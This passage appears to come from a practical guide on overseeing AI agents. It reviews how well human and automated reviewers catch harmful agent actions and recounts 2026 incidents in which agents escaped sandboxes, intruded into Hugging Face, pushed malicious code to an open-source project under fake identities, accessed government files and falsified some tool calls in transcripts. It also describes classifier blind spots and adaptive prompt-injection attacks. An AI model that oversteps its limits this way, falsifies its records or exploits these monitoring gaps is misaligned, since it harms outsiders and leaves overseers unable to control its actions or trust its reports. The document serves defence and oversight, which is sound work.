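The monitor can also act without a reviewer. When it blocked violations and unknowns, one agent's harmful actions went ahead in 6 of 120 attacked runs instead of 52, and another's in 7 instead of 58. Each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. Both agents ran on small models, and the attacks followed prepared templates, so an organisation shouldn't expect the same figures.

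### Why people miss what is in front of them

The studies measured different things, but setting the results side by side suggests why the rates vary so much.

| Study | Reviewers | Harmful or unwanted share | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people approving each action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain screen | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
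| Hossain and colleagues, consequence screen | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | 76% |

People caught a much larger share of harmful requests when those requests were common. The studies differ in other ways, so rarity may not fully explain the gap. But harmful actions in real work are much rarer than one in two, so a team that assumes a 76% catch rate is probably overestimating how many its reviewers will catch.

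Habit would produce this pattern, because people who see one harmless request after another learn to approve them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% had become less careful over time and 20.6% approved by default. People tend to overstate how careful they are in such surveys, so careful reading is probably rarer than these figures suggest.

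Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from making too many decisions. Several interviewees said they clicked through requests because there were too many or a deadline was near. Fatigue and habit could both explain why Anthropic's testers got worse during a session. But the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands while still fresh, so shorter shifts would solve only a small part of the problem.

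Sometimes even a careful reviewer can't tell what an action will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest demonstrated an attack or pointed out a weakness. Missing or inadequate user review contributed in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a routine-looking command to set up a program can run a script whose contents never appear in the prompt. Dramatic cases are more likely to be reported publicly, so these reports show how approval fails but not how often.

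In the invoice example, the evidence is available but scattered. A reviewer cannot learn what is in the attachment from the final request, however carefully they read it, and a reviewer with a full log still has to find the two events that matter.

Automation bias also makes reviewers less likely to catch harmful actions. Participants in *Are You Sure?* concentrated on finishing their task, and some checked the agent's first few answers and trusted the rest. Warnings could backfire. Some participants who missed the attack said the warnings had made them feel safer, because they took them as a sign that the system was well protected.

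### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it has blind spots of its own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how this one handles an action:

1. Reading and searching files go ahead, as do actions that match the user's own narrow rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because developers can review and reverse them with version control.
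3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, goes to a classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast check gives only a yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about the same information and makes the final decision. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person takes over.

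The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and text planted in a web page or file doesn't reach it. But the classifier also can't determine where a value came from. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

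In Anthropic's first published tests, the full classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

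A low false alarm rate can still mean that most blocks are mistakes. If a similar reviewer checked the support assistant's 12,000 daily tool calls and 12 of them were harmful, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate would lead it to stop about 10 harmful calls and 48 harmless ones. The fast check alone missed only 6.6% of the real cases but raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary calls. At those rates, it would catch about one more harmful call a day but stop about 1,000 harmless ones.

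Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from the safety company Apollo Research, which designed attacks to defeat it. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

In another outside test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models with auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance to attacks. The test of OpenAI's Codex is better evidence for automated review, because more attacks succeeded without the reviewer. Its reviewer cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%, and OpenAI has since released a newer version.

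### When the user's request is ambiguous

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently in April. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests about running software systems. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves open what the agent may touch, how much it may affect or how risky the action may be. The researchers judged 253 resulting actions against fixed answers.

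Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because 36.8% of all the actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file.

The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did check. It blocked 29.7% of the harmful ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so its decisions were no better than chance.

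This result is compatible with Anthropic's 89%, which came from clearly dangerous commands. Ji and colleagues chose deliberately hard requests, and their test predates the improvements Anthropic announced in August. But their result fits Anthropic's own finding that the classifier struggles to judge what the user has agreed to. It also means that the 89% figure can't be applied to vague requests, which are common in everyday work. The person who made a vague request has an advantage over any classifier because they know what they meant.

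This reviewer's mistakes matter more now that more people depend on it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Reviewing effects instead of commands

Reviewers, human or automated, miss some harmful actions because they see only the text of a command. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a settings file. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPER, a system that first runs each command in an isolated environment and records what changes. A model then compares the changes with the user's request, and the software either keeps or undoes them.

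On a benchmark of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with CAPER, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, run with another company's model as its classifier. On 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool, 7.8% ended in harm with CAPER and 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. CAPER blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks with a harmless tool, so it wasn't refusing everything.

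CAPER's developers ran these tests themselves. The system has to cut off network access during the trial run because data that leaves the isolated environment can't be retrieved. The method therefore suits file changes much better than refunds or emails, unless the outside service offers a test mode.

### What to change in a review

Yan's study supports the retailer's existing practice of using code to make decisions where it can. Participants could choose "ask" as a middle option between "allow" and "never", but they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that their "ask" rules sent back to them.

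The requests that still reach a team leader, including any that the software marks as unknown, need a better screen than "approve refund of £240?". Suppose a customer says a parcel never arrived, but the courier disagrees. The retailer could build this screen from its traces:

- Rule: a refund for a lost parcel needs the courier's confirmation.
- Action: refund £240 to the card that paid for the order.
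- Consequence: the courier's record shows the parcel as delivered, and the only evidence of loss is the customer's email. The refund would bring the customer's 30-day total to £410.
- Missing evidence: the courier has not supplied a signature or a photograph.
- Reversal: staff can cancel the refund until the evening's payment batch, but recovering it later would be difficult.

The software should take each fact from a record and link to that record, because the assistant's summary could repeat claims from a manipulated email. If the amount or recipient changes after approval, the approval should lapse.

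An alert should interrupt the reviewer only if it comes with something quick to check. In *Are You Sure?*, interrupting alerts raised the share of people who noticed a problem from 6% to 40% when they could check a cover letter, but only from 8% to 15% when they had to compare travel options. For example, an alert could show the courier's status next to the customer's claim so that the reviewer doesn't have to search for it.

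Delaying reversible actions is often better than asking about each one. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together. The agent can also see the effects of each command and undo its own mistakes. In 11 tests with hidden damage, agents corrected the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three waited for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The retailer could similarly hold replies for a few minutes, so that a reviewer who spots a problem in one can stop others like it.

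Reviewers also need a way to show how much a refusal covers. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several of an agent's requests, then watched it carry on by another route and didn't know whether the new route respected the refusal. The researchers recommend letting people choose between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. If a team leader refuses the £240 refund because the claim looks false, the software should also stop the assistant from offering a voucher or splitting the refund into smaller payments. The researchers also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. A team leader who has approved 50 refunds in a row may have stopped reading, so the software shouldn't take that record as permission to stop asking.

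## What three incidents in 2026 showed about the controls

In mid-2026, AI agents at OpenAI and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, went beyond the limits their operators had set and acted on other organisations' systems. Three of these incidents are publicly documented in enough detail to compare. In each one, someone had decided what the agents could connect to, software had recorded what they did, and people had a chance to react, although none of the incidents involved an ordinary business assistant.

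### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack by running them as agents in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access. The agents installed software through an internal package manager, which OpenAI hosted so that the sandboxes wouldn't have to contact public sites. However, the package manager could reach the internet, and agents could write to it as well as download from it. Agents that should have worked separately used it to exchange messages and to reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had planned for. Between 11 and 13 July, agents got into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

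The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date | Event | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet | An internal team sees instances of both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to one evaluation and identify the message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
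| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents takes the package manager down | Staff open an incident, find that agents have gained administrator control, and take the service offline |
| 7–8 July | Agents regain both channels on 8 July | Staff had resumed the evaluations the day before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | OpenAI contacts it the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data |
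| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual use of credentials | Staff investigate and begin stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | The two companies' records match | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

A map that showed packages flowing from the package manager to the agents would have been accurate but incomplete. It also needed to show whatever the agents could write, and that the package manager passed requests on to the internet. In EchoLeak, Microsoft's list of approved addresses also failed to account for a service that passed requests on. Many of the agents shared one credential for the package manager, so the credential alone couldn't identify which agent had done what.

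People at OpenAI found the missing flows fairly early. One team had seen the messages and the internet access in late May, and the June responders knew about the message board. But the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the board, although their colleagues had identified it eight days before. They dealt with a faulty package manager. Staff blocked the known weakness, removed the shared credential from new work and told the software's developer about the flaw. These repairs were sensible but didn't address why agents were using the service to talk to each other.

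The purpose of the evaluation may explain the on-call advice in June. A hacking test should produce signs of hacking, so the responders may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. A rule like the retailer's for undeclared flows would have helped, because somebody would have had to approve the message board or close it, whatever they thought of the run.

Once the two companies compared their records, they could quickly establish who was responsible. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and had also found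 the name of OpenAI's package manager and an outside account that OpenAI's staff had just identified. When OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer three days earlier, neither company had been able to make the connection from its own records.

Some of the agents' records were unreliable. The evaluation nonprofit METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsified tool calls. METR described the falsification as small-scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true if the transcripts and those logs were recorded at different points, which would be another reason to keep a recorder where the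 agents cannot tamper with it.

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, but hadn't switched them on for these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened. Staff had also let the run continue after an alert two weeks before the breach, so another alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

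OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rightly requires them to justify continuing rather than pausing. But in the September case described earlier, weeks after OpenAI announced the rule, staff still took two and a half hours to stop a run because they were unsure whether it should end.

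### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI gave its agents internet access both to let them download tools for a simulated hacking exercise and to test them under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

The connection would therefore have appeared on any reasonable map, but without a limit that matched its purpose. An agent that only needs to download tools doesn't need to post messages to strangers. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Leaving the connection open became riskier even though the connection itself had not changed, which is why a change of model is one of the triggers recommended earlier for updating a data-flow map.

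The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The evaluation team began reading the agent's records within minutes and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

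An hour is fast, but the agents had already been active for about three days. AISI had no live monitoring designed for this evaluation. The alert also depended on an unusual kind of traffic, so an agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated searches and expert readers, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. After a serious incident, someone has to search every run, because a sample can miss all the affected ones. If AISI had read only 12 runs chosen at random, it would have had about a one-in-three chance of finding none of the ten.

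Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, but the counts aren't failure rates because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and material on the public internet, and later agents found and used them. Here, too, agents that appeared separate could write to a shared place, in this case a public website.

AISI could list what the agents did from the records, but it could not be certain when an agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed the whole situation was part of the test. AISI called the evidence on this mixed.

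The malicious code did no known harm because people outside AISI were careful. The project's maintainer rejected it, even though the agent had created fake identities to press for approval. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only inside an isolated environment.

The maintainer did better than most of the reviewers in the previous section, but in a quite different situation. Open-source maintainers expect bad contributions from strangers, know their own code and have to deal with the consequences of a mistake. They also don't normally see the same request 50 times in an afternoon. One refusal can't establish a catch rate, and AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer had also never agreed to serve as the last safeguard in someone else's experiment.

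### Services Australia

The third incident was the last to come to light, although it happened first, in June. OpenAI gave an experimental model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics, but it gained access to non-public files behind the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and apologised for how it had handled the response. It found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records.

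The usual dates are 18 June for the access and 10 September for the notification, a gap of 84 days. The first is an American date and the second an Australian one. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, puts both on Australian time. The access then took place early on 19 June and the gap was just under 83 days. It breaks down as follows:

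- For 54 days, nobody noticed. OpenAI began to review old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident, and its security team had documented the access by 12 August.
- For another 29 days, OpenAI knew and the agency didn't.
- The email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September, in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived.
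- A weekend followed. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that it informed the Australian Signals Directorate the same day.
- The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

Both organisations had a gap in their data-flow maps. OpenAI probably counted a government statistics site as a public source, although part of what lay behind it was private. The task was meant to stay within public sources, but no software could enforce that limit. Services Australia evidently didn't know that there was a path from a public page to its internal files.

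Apparently nothing in the agency's records alerted it to the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the access (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

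OpenAI was able to reconstruct the visit from its logs nearly two months later, but its first reconstruction may not have been complete. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Its statement 18 days later, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the items the model retrieved. OpenAI may have found more in the meantime, or it may have used "credentials" in two different senses. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no reason to change its passwords.

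This weakens Kwon's explanation for the 29-day delay, which was that OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts before it told anyone. The facts still weren't final when the wait ended. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon also said staff had thought of the matter as a technical one and looked for technical contacts. OpenAI now says it will notify affected organisations even when it has only partial information. Some early notices will be wrong, but recipients can start preserving their own logs straight away.

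Information Age reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. The week before the hearing, the company said it was spending over US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. Kwon said that with real-time monitoring in place, the company was able to tell the New South Wales government about a later incident within 48 hours.

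### Where the time went

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI | Services Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the map | The package manager could carry messages and pass on requests | Nothing limited the internet connection to its purpose | A public website led to private files |
| Start of activity to first sign | About 2 weeks | 3 days | 54 days |
| First sign | Staff saw it in late May | General security monitoring | Review of old records |
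| First sign to decisive action | About 8 weeks, until OpenAI shut the evaluation down | Under an hour, until AISI stopped the runs | 29 days, until OpenAI notified the agency |
| What the records established | Which company's agents were responsible, within a day of the final alert | Every known unsanctioned action, after a review of all runs | What the model accessed, with a later change about credentials |
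| Human decision that mattered most | Letting the run continue in June | Stopping everything at once | Waiting for more facts |

Most of OpenAI's delay came after people had noticed something wrong. AISI's delay came before the alert, and in Australia there were long delays both before and after the discovery. Better detection would therefore have helped AISI more than OpenAI, which in June and July mainly needed to pass what one group knew to the people making the next decision.

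AISI's staff also had an easier decision. Data leaving a test system through an anonymity network has few innocent explanations, and the first record they opened showed an attack on a real project. OpenAI's staff saw odd behaviour inside their own network, with no known victim. The clarity of the signs partly explains the difference in speed. An organisation can't count on clear signs, so it can decide beforehand that an unexplained connection is reason enough to pause.

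In all three cases the agents reached people or organisations that had no part in the work. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, the open-source maintainer refused the code, and Services Australia needed someone to tell it. An operator's data-flow map rarely includes such outsiders, and they cannot see the operator's traces, so they depend on being told promptly.

### How much weight three cases can bear

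These incidents can't show how often agents exceed their limits. They are public because somebody noticed them, and OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations suggest that there were many more. Two of the three also come from the same company, whose practices may not be typical.

The conditions were also unusual. The first two incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, with safeguards deliberately reduced. The Australian incident is more relevant to everyday use because it began with an ordinary research question, but that model also ran without the full safeguards of a public product. In OpenAI's later experiments, using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking tests more than a hundredfold. A support assistant built on a released model is probably much less likely to behave this way, though these cases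 don't show how much less likely.

Most of the public information about the incidents comes from the organisations that made the mistakes. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for their review and took no payment from the company, but they mainly examined the period from 7 to 13 July and did not establish when OpenAI learned of the agents' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review. US Senator Josh Hawley, who has opened an investigation, objects that the reviewers could not query the model involved in 95% of the attack activity.

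Fortune also describes evidence from outside researchers that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers inferred that staff had found the agents and shut them down. If the researchers are right, OpenAI had another early warning and apparently chose not to disclose it.

AISI's account is also self-reported, and AISI intends to work with METR on an outside review. The Australian timeline is the easiest to trust for the government's side of events because it rests on emails and texts that officials wrote at the time. It contains less information about what happened inside OpenAI between August and September.

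None of this casts doubt on the dates, and the organisations had little reason to invent decisions that embarrass them. Their explanations of why the incidents happened, and their claims about which new safeguard would have prevented them, deserve more caution.

### What the retailer can change

The retailer's support assistant has no hacking tasks, but some of the same weaknesses could affect it. It shares a memory database with the marketing department's agent, and the two agents could use it to leave each other messages too, unless the retailer makes one agent's access read-only.

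Changing the model already triggers an update of the map. The policy behind each permission should also name the model it was written for, so that a judgement about an old model isn't applied to a new one without anyone noticing.

Anyone who sees unexplained behaviour needs one place to report it, and whoever handles the next incident should read those reports first. A small team can use a shared log. OpenAI's late-May observation would have been far more useful on 5 July if the people in charge had known about it.

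If a problem took 54 days to find, the model provider would already have deleted its copies of the context windows, which it keeps for 30 days. The retailer would still have its own text of ordinary tickets, which it keeps for 90 days. But if the problem took 83 days to find, the retailer would have only a week left to suspend deletion.

Another company's agent may also get into the retailer's systems one day. A warning sent to the retailer's public address would go to the shared support inbox, where the assistant would read it first and might answer it as a complaint. The retailer should publish a separate security address, forward messages sent there to a named person and a deputy, and make sure someone checks it at weekends.

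## Testing whether the controls work

A control that has stopped working often looks the same as one with nothing to report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons didn't work on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. A setting meant only for Anthropic's own staff had switched off the blocking and the logging, so no monitoring system detected the fault. According to a Russian-language report, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), about 50,000 contractors and 133 million conversations passed through these platforms in that time. Anthropic later searched the raw transcripts and found no clear malicious use, but it acknowledged that the discovery made other undiscovered problems more likely.

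A daily test request that the filters should have blocked would probably have exposed the fault within a day. Somebody can test the retailer's controls the same way, by creating a case with a known right answer, sending it through the live system and checking what happens.

### Marked records for the map

The nightly comparison of declared and observed flows already gives the map a simple measure:

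share declared = observed flows on the map / all observed flows

In the retailer's first week, 13 of 19 observed flows (68%) were on the map. The share should approach 100% as owners declare or close the rest. A team can also raise the share by declaring every flow it finds, including those that shouldn't exist, so it should also report how many flows it closed.

This measure leaves out flows that no recording captures. To look for those, the retailer can plant marked records:

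1. Invent ten customers, each with a surname, email address and phone number that exist nowhere else.
2. Put each one in a different place, such as the order database, a memory note, an email attachment or a closed ticket. If a marker turns up elsewhere, the team then knows where it came from.
3. Send the assistant some tickets from these customers.
4. Wait at least a month, so that monthly jobs have run.
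5. Search every store within reach for the markers, including logs, backups and search indexes, and watch the invented customers' mailboxes.
6. Compare each place where a marker turned up with the map.

Suppose testers record a made-up customer only in a memory note, and a marketing email later arrives for that customer. The test has found a flow from the memory store to the marketing department that is missing from the map. A planted password works in a similar way if any attempt to use it raises an alert.

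Not finding a marker is weaker evidence than finding one, because the assistant may have summarised a note and dropped the surname. Each invented customer should therefore also have an odd complaint that a summary would keep. A text search also misses encrypted copies, and the retailer has to ask its suppliers to search their own systems.

The test also gives a rough estimate of how many flows remain unknown. Suppose the traffic records include 19 flows, and the markers reveal ten, eight of which are also in the traffic records. The records then include 80% of the flows that the markers revealed. If they include the same share of all flows, the total is 19 / 0.8, or about 24. The two lists together contain 21 flows, so about three remain unknown. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

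With only ten flows to compare, the true total could be between the 21 already found and about 39. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because flows that are easy to find by one method tend to be easy to find by the other.

### Reconstructing outputs from their traces

In a reconstruction drill, someone who didn't build the assistant receives a refund number or a sent message and has to explain it from the records alone. They answer the four questions from Maya's case: who acted, what the assistant read, why the system allowed the action and what changed. An answer counts only if it cites a record. The retailer reports the share of outputs the person fully reconstructed, and the median and longest reconstruction times.

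The sample should come from the payment service's list of refunds and the mail server's list of sent messages. If the team drew it from the traces, it could never include an output without a trace. Some of the outputs should be close to their deletion date, because a refund from ten months ago may be harder to explain than one from last week if nobody kept the version of the policy it was based on.

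A reconstruction can be complete but wrong, so a few outputs in each drill should come from staged tickets, where the tester wrote the customer's email and knows the answers. For example, the tester could use one ticket to plant a false claim in a memory note and have it affect a later ticket. The investigator passes if they trace the claim back to the original email.

The retailer also needs to know whether anyone would notice a missing record. The tester works on a copy of the log that the usual checks read, and makes three changes at different times:

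- Delete an entry from the middle of a run. The hash chain should expose this at the next check.
- Delete the day's last entry. Only a comparison with the hash and entry count stored outside the company can reveal this.
- Remove a whole run that included a refund, and rebuild the chain without it. The payment service's confirmations should then include a refund with no trace.

The test measures how long it takes for a person to respond. If the software raises an alert in a channel nobody reads, the test has failed.

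### Planted requests and halt drills

Each day, team leaders approve about 20 refunds of more than £200. To measure how often they catch false requests, a tester adds one each working day at a random time. Each false request uses an invented order and has a flaw that a careful reviewer could find on the screen, such as a courier's record that contradicts the customer's claim. The gateway recognises the invented orders and never passes these requests to the payment service, so the company loses no money if a reviewer approves one by mistake. Neither the reviewers nor the assistant can see the list of planted requests.

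After 25 working days, the team leaders have judged 25 planted requests and about 500 real ones. Their catch rate is the share of planted requests they refused. Their false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests they refused. To measure it, a second person checks the real requests they refused and counts the harmless ones. If the team leaders refused 25 of 500 harmless requests, the false alarm rate is 5%.

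One false request in 21 is probably more than the retailer gets from real fraudsters. People catch a larger share of harmful requests when such requests are common, so the test is likely to overstate how well the reviewers do in normal work. Planting one false request a week would be more realistic but would take almost half a year to produce 25 results.

The retailer should tell its reviewers that planted requests exist, without saying when they will come. Airports do this with X-ray screeners, whose software sometimes inserts a weapon into the image of a real bag. Knowing about the tests may make reviewers more careful, which is welcome as long as the tests continue. But with only a handful of planted requests per reviewer, the results are far too noisy to rank individuals.

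A halt drill starts with a false alert at a time the responders don't know in advance. The tester records when someone opens the alert, when someone decides to stop the assistant, when the last model output arrives, when outside services start to reject each key, and when the queued actions are gone. The tester records each time separately because a slow decision and a slow service need different fixes.

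The tester times the halt until the assistant can no longer have any effect, regardless of what the dashboard shows. After the halt, the tester tries every key and checks that a planted refund has disappeared from the evening's payment batch. A typical failure would be a payment service that accepts an old access token for another hour. At its average rate, the assistant makes more than 80 calls during a halt that takes ten minutes.

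A drill on a copy of the system avoids delaying customers, but it can't show whether the live keys stop working. It is reasonable to interrupt the live system for a few minutes at a quiet hour to find out.

### What small numbers of tests can show

Suppose the team leaders refuse 20 of the 25 planted requests, a catch rate of 80%. With so few requests, luck could have moved the result a long way. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval, a range calculated so that about 95 out of 100 such ranges contain the true rate:

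```
(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. For 20 out of 25, the interval runs from about 61% to 91%. Halving the width takes about four times as many trials. For example, the interval for 80 out of 100 is 71% to 87%.

A wide interval can still be enough to make a decision. If 1 in 100 large refunds is wrongful and loses the retailer £300, a 50p review breaks even at a catch rate of 0.50 / (0.01 × 300), or about 17%. The lower end of the interval is far above that, so the reviews are worth keeping. But the retailer can't use the test to tell whether a new approval screen has raised the catch rate from 60% to 80%, because the interval for 15 out of 25, about 41% to 77%, overlaps heavily with the interval for 20 out of 25.

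A test with no failures also leaves some doubt. If an automated check blocks all 60 planted calls, its true failure rate could still be about 5%, by the same 3/n rule that applied to an agent on probation. A check with that failure rate would block all 60 calls in about one test out of 22. The calls also have to differ from each other, because sending the same email 60 times is closer to one trial than to 60.

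The share of harmful actions that gets past two reviewers depends on whether they miss the same ones. Suppose an automated reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions, and the person who checks the actions it approves would miss 80% of all harmful actions if working alone. If their errors are independent, 10% × 80% = 8% of harmful actions get through. If the person misses everything that the software misses, 10% get through, the same as with no human review.

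Real errors seem closer to the second figure. In Anthropic's test, if the errors had been independent, people would have blocked about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, but they blocked six. An organisation can send every planted action to both reviewers, even when one has already blocked it, and count the ones that both miss. It shouldn't rely on multiplying two published miss rates.

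### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

Teams can test human reviewers by planting refunds for them to check. To test how an agent responds to prompt injection, many teams start with AgentDojo, the benchmark used in most tests of data-flow rules. Each trial pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that software checks the tool calls and the final state of the simulated accounts to decide whether the attack succeeded, so the agent can't pass just by claiming it refused.

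Attack success rates depend on how attempts are counted. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested seven wordings of the attack on each of 130 combinations of task and goal, and counted an attack as successful if any of the seven worked. Averaging over all 910 trials would give a lower figure for the same agent. An agent can also score well by not acting, as a support assistant would on a refund fraud test if it never issued refunds. With its usual instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero, but the traces showed that it had often put off vaguely specified payments. The researchers then told it to act without asking for clarification, so that inaction wouldn't be counted as resistance.

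Current scores depend heavily on which attacker is used in the test. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes an attacker that succeeded in more than 70% of AgentDojo's scenarios. A model writes one injection for each of 132 known techniques, then revises the failures using another model's comments. Against Qwen3.6-35B, a model with public weights, the attacker found working attacks for more than 90% of the techniques. None of the other attackers compared did so for more than 65%.

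Testing with a fixed set of attacks overstates protection because a defence can learn to recognise their wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapt to earlier results. A model reviews which injections have worked so far, proposes an explanation, and writes the next one. PIGuard, a filter for planted text, stopped all the fixed attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

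GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and the rate would probably be lower on a newer one. But the attacker in this test didn't know which defence it faced or what the user had asked for, and learned only whether its attempts succeeded. A real fraudster can learn that by emailing the retailer and waiting for a refund. Of the five defences that had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on this agent, only Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent can make, also withstood the adaptive ones.

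*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that a defence should not be considered robust if its developers tested it only on a fixed benchmark. In their original evaluations, most of the twelve defences it studied had attack success rates close to zero. Adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, as Damianakis and Psounis recount.

The number of attempts and the range of techniques also affect the result. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test of Gemini 3.8 Flash in which a general adaptive attacker succeeded in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. An attacker restricted to one technique, which disguises planted text as a new turn in the conversation, succeeded in 64%. Reporting only the 40% figure would have hidden the model's worst weakness. In another test they cite, a search that kept repeating what worked succeeded more often than one that tried new approaches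 (45.5% against 40%), but it found 24 distinct weaknesses, compared with 81 for the exploratory search.

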